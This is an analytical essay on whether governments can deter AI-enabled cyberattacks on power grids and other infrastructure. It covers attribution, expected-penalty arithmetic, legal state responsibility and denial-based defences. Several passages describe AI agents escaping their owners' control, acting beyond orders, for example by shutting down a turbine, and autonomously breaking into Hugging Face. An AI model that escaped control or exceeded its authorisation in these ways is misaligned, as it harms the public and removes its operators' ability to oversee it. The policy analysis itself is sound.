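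Attackers can also easily repeat cheap attacks. Suppose better defences cut the chance of success to 10 percent. A single attempt gains an average of 0.8 after costs, less than the expected penalty of 1.6. But ten attempts cost only 2 in total and have a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once, for an average gain of about 4.5 after costs. If the government can impose its penalty of 4 only once, even certain punishment would not deter this attacker. In practice, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

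Threats of punishment can fail to deter for several reasons. Punishing a state can lead to escalation, and attackers who expect the victim to back down for that reason will see little risk of punishment. A leader who wants revenge or prestige may welcome the blame. Attackers can also misjudge their chances and go ahead with an attack that isn't worth the risk. Finally, the threatened penalty has to add to what the attacker already faces. Russia has been under broad sanctions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so a few more travel bans and asset freezes are unlikely to deter it.

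### Whether AI makes sabotage easier to deny

Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that states have strong reasons to build agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks without human help. They worry most that such an agent could copy itself across the internet and escape its owner's control, but some of their points also apply to deterrence. Offensive cyber tools are fairly cheap and their use is easy to deny, so they give small states unusual leverage. The tools also spread, as they did after the Shadow Brokers group published NSA hacking tools. A ban would be hard to verify, because a state that showed inspectors the flaws that its weapon exploits would help others fix them.

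If that is right, attacks will become cheaper for many governments at once, and investigators will have more suspects. But a state's ability to deny an attack also depends on how clearly the circumstances implicate it. European governments blamed Russia for the attack on Polish energy plants even though specialists disagreed about which Russian agency was responsible. The choice of target and the war in Ukraine would have pointed to Moscow even if an agent had done all the hacking. Inferring responsibility from circumstances is less reliable when several states have a motive, and it would have failed in the Hugging Face intrusion, which nobody had ordered.

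Some sponsors also want the victim to know who they are. An anonymous blackout can't force a government to change its policy, because the government doesn't know whose demands to meet. An untraceable agent is therefore of limited use for coercion and much more useful to a state that only wants to do damage.

Governments have rarely waited for proof that would satisfy a court before punishing someone. The EU and Britain blamed Russia's Centre 16 for the attack in Poland without publishing their evidence. If AI removes clues from victims' computers but governments still have informants and intercepted messages, they can keep punishing attackers much as before.

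But lowering the standard of proof too far would weaken deterrence, because a state that may be punished even if it doesn't attack has less reason to hold back. If q is the chance that it will be punished for something it didn't do, attacking raises its expected punishment by only (p − q)C. In the first example, careless accusations that raised q from zero to 20 percent would cut this increase from 1.6 to 0.8, and the attack would become worthwhile.

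Dubber and Lazar also expect some states to want a "cyber dead hand", an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the state's leadership or cuts it off from the internet. This could appeal to countries that can't afford nuclear weapons. An enemy could no longer avoid retaliation by striking first. But the agent would have to decide whom to attack, perhaps within minutes, using evidence that investigators often need weeks to check. A false flag could lead it to attack an innocent country.

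### Whether cyberattacks could become as damaging as bombs

In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) think AI will make cyberattacks much more powerful. They accept that cyberattacks have so far had little effect on the course of wars, partly because victims can usually repair the damage, but they attribute this limited effect mainly to the limits of human labour. An AI system could monitor its access to many targets at once, find new ways in when defenders closed old ones, and attack again after each repair.

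One proposal is to compare the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. Suppose attackers disable five substations a day and crews restore three. After 30 days, 60 substations are out of service. Each one may be repairable, but people without electricity would hardly notice the difference between these outages and permanent destruction.

Crews can slow attackers by disconnecting a substation and running it by hand, as Ukrainian staff did. A faster agent then gains nothing there. Wrecked equipment is a bigger problem, because replacing the largest transformers can take from 18 months to three years, but no published test has shown an AI agent causing such damage. Bahrami and colleagues suggest using AI benchmarks to estimate the speed of attack, but a grid operator can't tell from a score in a hacking exercise how many substations it would lose in a day.

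The paper acknowledges that no complete public example exists of the kind of campaign it describes. Its closest case is a series of attacks on Iran between 2021 and 2025, which it attributes to Israel. Hackers disabled most of Iran's petrol stations in October 2021 and again in December 2023, although Iran had had two years to improve its defences. This is good evidence that attackers can hit the same target twice, but weak evidence about AI, because the paper infers AI's role from Israel's military targeting systems and an Arabic language model, and cites no traces of AI in the attacks themselves. The series also includes the 2021 railway attack, which Check Point Research had linked to Indra, a group it thought was probably not run by a state.

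The attacks on Iran also did little to coerce it. Bahrami and colleagues found no confirmed change in Iran's behaviour, but they argue that AI could make cyber threats more credible. At present, a state that reveals its access to an enemy's power grid to threaten it gives the enemy a chance to remove that access. A state whose AI kept finding new ways in could reveal one and still have others. But the enemy would be unable to verify the others, and a bluffing state would make the same claim.

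If AI makes attacks more destructive, it will also give victims a stronger reason to respond. Suppose the benefit of a successful attack rises from 10 to 100 and the penalty rises from 4 to 40. With a 30 percent chance of success and a cost of 0.2, the attacker gains 29.8 on average before any punishment. At a 40 percent chance of punishment, the expected penalty is 16, so the attack is still worthwhile. At 80 percent, the expected penalty is 32, which is enough to deter the attacker.

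A rise of that size would fit Lindsay's view that deterrence works where it is needed most. Such deterrence would do less to protect a small waterworks, because AI could make attacks on it much cheaper without making them serious enough to provoke a strong response.

### When agents could run a whole campaign

How soon AI changes this calculation depends partly on when agents can run long attacks without people. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks an AI model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. On software tasks, GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, reached about 6.6 hours, and the length models could handle had been doubling roughly every seven months. On hacking tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute found a length of about 80 minutes in 2025 and a doubling time of roughly eight months.

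Suppose running a whole campaign is like completing a task that takes a person a month, or about 192 working hours. If the trends continue, the wait is:

doubling time × log₂(192 ÷ current length in hours)

The software trend gives 7 × 4.9, or about 34 months, which points to autumn 2028. The hacking trend gives 8 × 7.2, or about 57 months from mid-2025, which points to spring 2030.

These dates depend heavily on the assumptions. A 50 percent success rate is too low for a step that an attacker can try only once. At an 80 percent success rate, GPT-5.2 could manage only 55-minute tasks, and the software date moves to mid-2030. A campaign equivalent to six months of work would delay either date by about another year and a half. METR's trend is only a pattern from a few years of data, although Bahrami and colleagues call it a "predictive scaling law".

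Later results suggest that break-ins may come sooner than those dates. By December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardened but unmonitored network on every run, and hackers were using ARTEX to carry out most of the steps in real intrusions. But neither result shows that an agent can stay hidden in a power company's defended network for months and then damage its equipment. Dubber and Lazar wrote in 2025 that the last stage of an attack, when the attacker acts on the target, was the hardest to automate. Public evidence still supports that claim for attacks on machinery.

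### Volt Typhoon was named but not kept out

In February 2024, American agencies and their partners announced that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had been inside US infrastructure networks, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies believed the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a future crisis or war. China has denied involvement.

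The agencies successfully attributed the intrusions in this case, naming both the group and the country. Detection was much less successful, because the hackers had been inside some networks for years before the announcement. Deterrence did not keep them out, but it may be preventing sabotage, since there is no public evidence that the group has used its access to damage anything. China may fear the response, or it may have had no reason to act yet.

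Breaking into a power grid's network and causing a blackout are separate decisions with different penalties. Governments mostly tolerate spying, so a state caught with access to a grid may face little more than an accusation, but it risks war if it uses that access to cut the power. AI could reduce the labour needed to keep access to many networks for years, but it would not reduce the risk of war from causing a blackout. AI agents may therefore lead to many more hidden intrusions before they lead to more blackouts. Any of those intruders could become dangerous in a crisis, when the victim would have little time to work out what they intended.

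*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) examines Volt Typhoon and ten other operations that governments or security companies had attributed to states, including Stuxnet and NotPetya. The technical attribution was comparatively strong, but legal consequences and compensation were almost absent. Because the study chose cases with public attributions, it can't show how often investigators succeed, but it does show that naming a state often leads to very little, a problem that better forensic tools won't fix.

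Volt Typhoon has been classed as an autonomous weapon on the grounds that no operator could review its targets continuously for five years. This classification is doubtful. People can break into a network, leave and come back months later, so keeping access for a long time doesn't require a machine that chooses its own targets.

### When a state is legally responsible

Analysis of state responsibility usually starts with the articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the actions of its organs, such as its army and intelligence services. If Russian military intelligence uses an AI agent to attack a power grid, Russia is responsible, even if the agent chooses each step.

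Under Article 8, a state is responsible for what people outside its government do on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a strict test for control in 1986, in a case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua. The state had to have effective control of the particular operation. Financing, organising and equipping a group, or even helping to choose its targets, was not enough. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later used a looser test of overall control, but Nayak and colleagues note that the Commission prefers the strict one.

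Under the strict test, a government could give a capable agent to a friendly hacking group, let the group choose the targets and argue that it never controlled the attack. An agent could be much more useful to the group than other support, because the group would need less training and supervision. Dubber and Lazar urge governments not to give such systems to proxies, mainly because a careless proxy could lose control of one.

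UN members have endorsed voluntary norms that government experts agreed on in 2015. Under one of them, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its services to the public. No court enforces the norm, and governments have repeatedly accused one another of attacks that would break it. Countries outside a dispute can still use the norm as a standard for judging an attack, which may make it easier for them to join in condemning the attack.

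### Agents that exceed their orders

Suppose an intelligence service tells an agent to copy files from a power company, and the agent shuts down a turbine on its own initiative. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the US Army's cyber institute write in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026) that current legal and policy frameworks don't settle who is responsible for such autonomous actions. Nayak and colleagues think that autonomy makes little difference to the state's responsibility but complicates that of individuals, since nobody may have intended the harm.

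The Commission's articles support their view of the state. Under Article 7, a state answers for officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions while acting in their official capacity. It would be odd if the state could escape responsibility by replacing the official with software. But the victim would also have to show that the state had broken a rule, and the UN norm covers only intentional damage. The spying state could say, perhaps truthfully, that the shutdown was an accident.

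Nayak and colleagues propose a treaty to close this gap. A state that authorised an autonomous cyber weapon would be responsible for the harm the weapon caused, unless the state could show that it had adequate control over the weapon and that the harm came from an action outside the weapon's programmed limits. For state agencies, this exemption could make the treaty weaker than Article 7, which makes no such exception for officials.

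The score for a state's control runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how well the state can understand, predict, stop and audit the system, and how much time it has to intervene. The ability to stop the system counts most, at 30 percent of the score. If the target is entirely civilian, such as a waterworks, the pass mark is 0.98. A hypothetical system with very good safeguards scored only 0.91, so states could hardly ever use the exemption after an attack on civilian infrastructure. But the weights are only illustrative, and when the researchers asked three instances of a language model to score the same system, the results ranged from 0.80 to 0.82. In a real dispute, the accused state would also hold most of the records needed to calculate the score.

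The law helps even less when an attack has no hostile sponsor, as in the Hugging Face intrusion. A private company is not an organ of the state, and its government would not have instructed it to attack anyone. The government may still have a duty to act once it knows that an agent on its territory is harming another country. Retaliation would deter nobody, because nobody had decided to attack. The threat of having to pay for the damage might still persuade companies to test their agents more carefully.

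### Proposals that don't rely on retaliation

Governments have several other options, and they affect different parts of the attacker's calculation.

| Proposal | Main effect | Works if the attacker is unknown? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for model providers | More records, so a better chance of naming the attacker | Partly | Misses open-weight models that attackers run themselves |
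| Duty to assist victims | Faster repair and investigation | Yes | A sponsor can refuse to help |
| Incident channels between states | Fewer mistaken retaliations | Yes | A guilty state can lie |
| Deterrence by denial | Lower chance of success and smaller gains | Yes | Slow and expensive across thousands of sites |

A liability law could make a model provider pay for damage if it failed to check its customers, keep records or respond to warnings. This would strengthen the provider's records, one of the few sources of evidence that AI adds. But if the penalties were too broad, they could discourage companies from disclosing incidents. OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a company that faced unlimited damages might have kept quiet. It would be better to reserve the heaviest penalties for companies that destroy or hide evidence.

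Under another of the 2015 UN norms, states should respond to appropriate requests for help from a country whose critical infrastructure is under attack. They can help before anyone knows who the attacker is, for example by sending engineers or asking a provider in their country to search its logs. A stronger duty could set a deadline of hours, since an AI agent may finish an intrusion in an afternoon. A refusal would look suspicious but would be weak evidence of guilt, because an innocent state may also not want foreigners to see its companies' records.

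In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel would be most useful if an agent escaped from one country and damaged something in the other, because the first country could warn the second before the second mistook the accident for an attack. A bare denial would achieve little, since a guilty government would also deny it. The first country would be more convincing if it handed over logs that matched what the victim had seen, as the stolen credentials did for OpenAI and Hugging Face, or shut the agent down while the victim watched its activity stop.

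Deterrence by denial can work by reducing the attacker's gains as well as the chance of success. In the example of the cheap attack, the government needed to raise the chance of punishment from 40 to more than 70 percent. Suppose the utility instead learns to restore service twice as fast, and this halves the attacker's benefit from 10 to 5. The attacker's expected gain is then 0.3 × 5 − 0.2, or 1.3, which is less than the expected penalty of 1.6. This deters the attack even though the chance of punishment is still 40 percent. Dubber and Lazar recommend manual controls, offline copies of important records and barriers between networks, all of which would also help against an agent that had escaped its owner.

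In *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling*, Vonk, Kononova and colleagues (2026) compared denial with punishment in a simulated contest between two states. They ran 1,000 versions of a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, varying each defensive measure's cost, its likelihood of dissuading the attacker and the amount of damage it prevented. The defender could share intelligence with allies, improve cyber resilience across society, use offensive cyber operations, keep the rival's technology out of its own market, threaten the rival openly or do nothing.

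Market restrictions were most often the best option. They are expensive, but they make an attack harder and limit the damage if one happens. Open threats and offensive operations ranged from the best option to one of the worst, because they did nothing to limit the damage if they failed to deter the attacker.

In another version, the defender knew exactly how the attacker weighed costs and benefits. The defender could then choose the cheapest measure that would prevent the attack, such as sharing intelligence, and attacks became rare.

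The simulation did not include AI, and its inputs came from published estimates and the judgment of seven analysts, so the exact ranking of the measures is not very reliable. The contrast between the two versions is more useful. A government may understand a long-standing rival well enough to choose a threat that works, but it knows much less about the thieves, copycats and small groups that could attack infrastructure if AI makes attacks cheap. Against them, it is safer to invest in measures that still help when deterrence fails.
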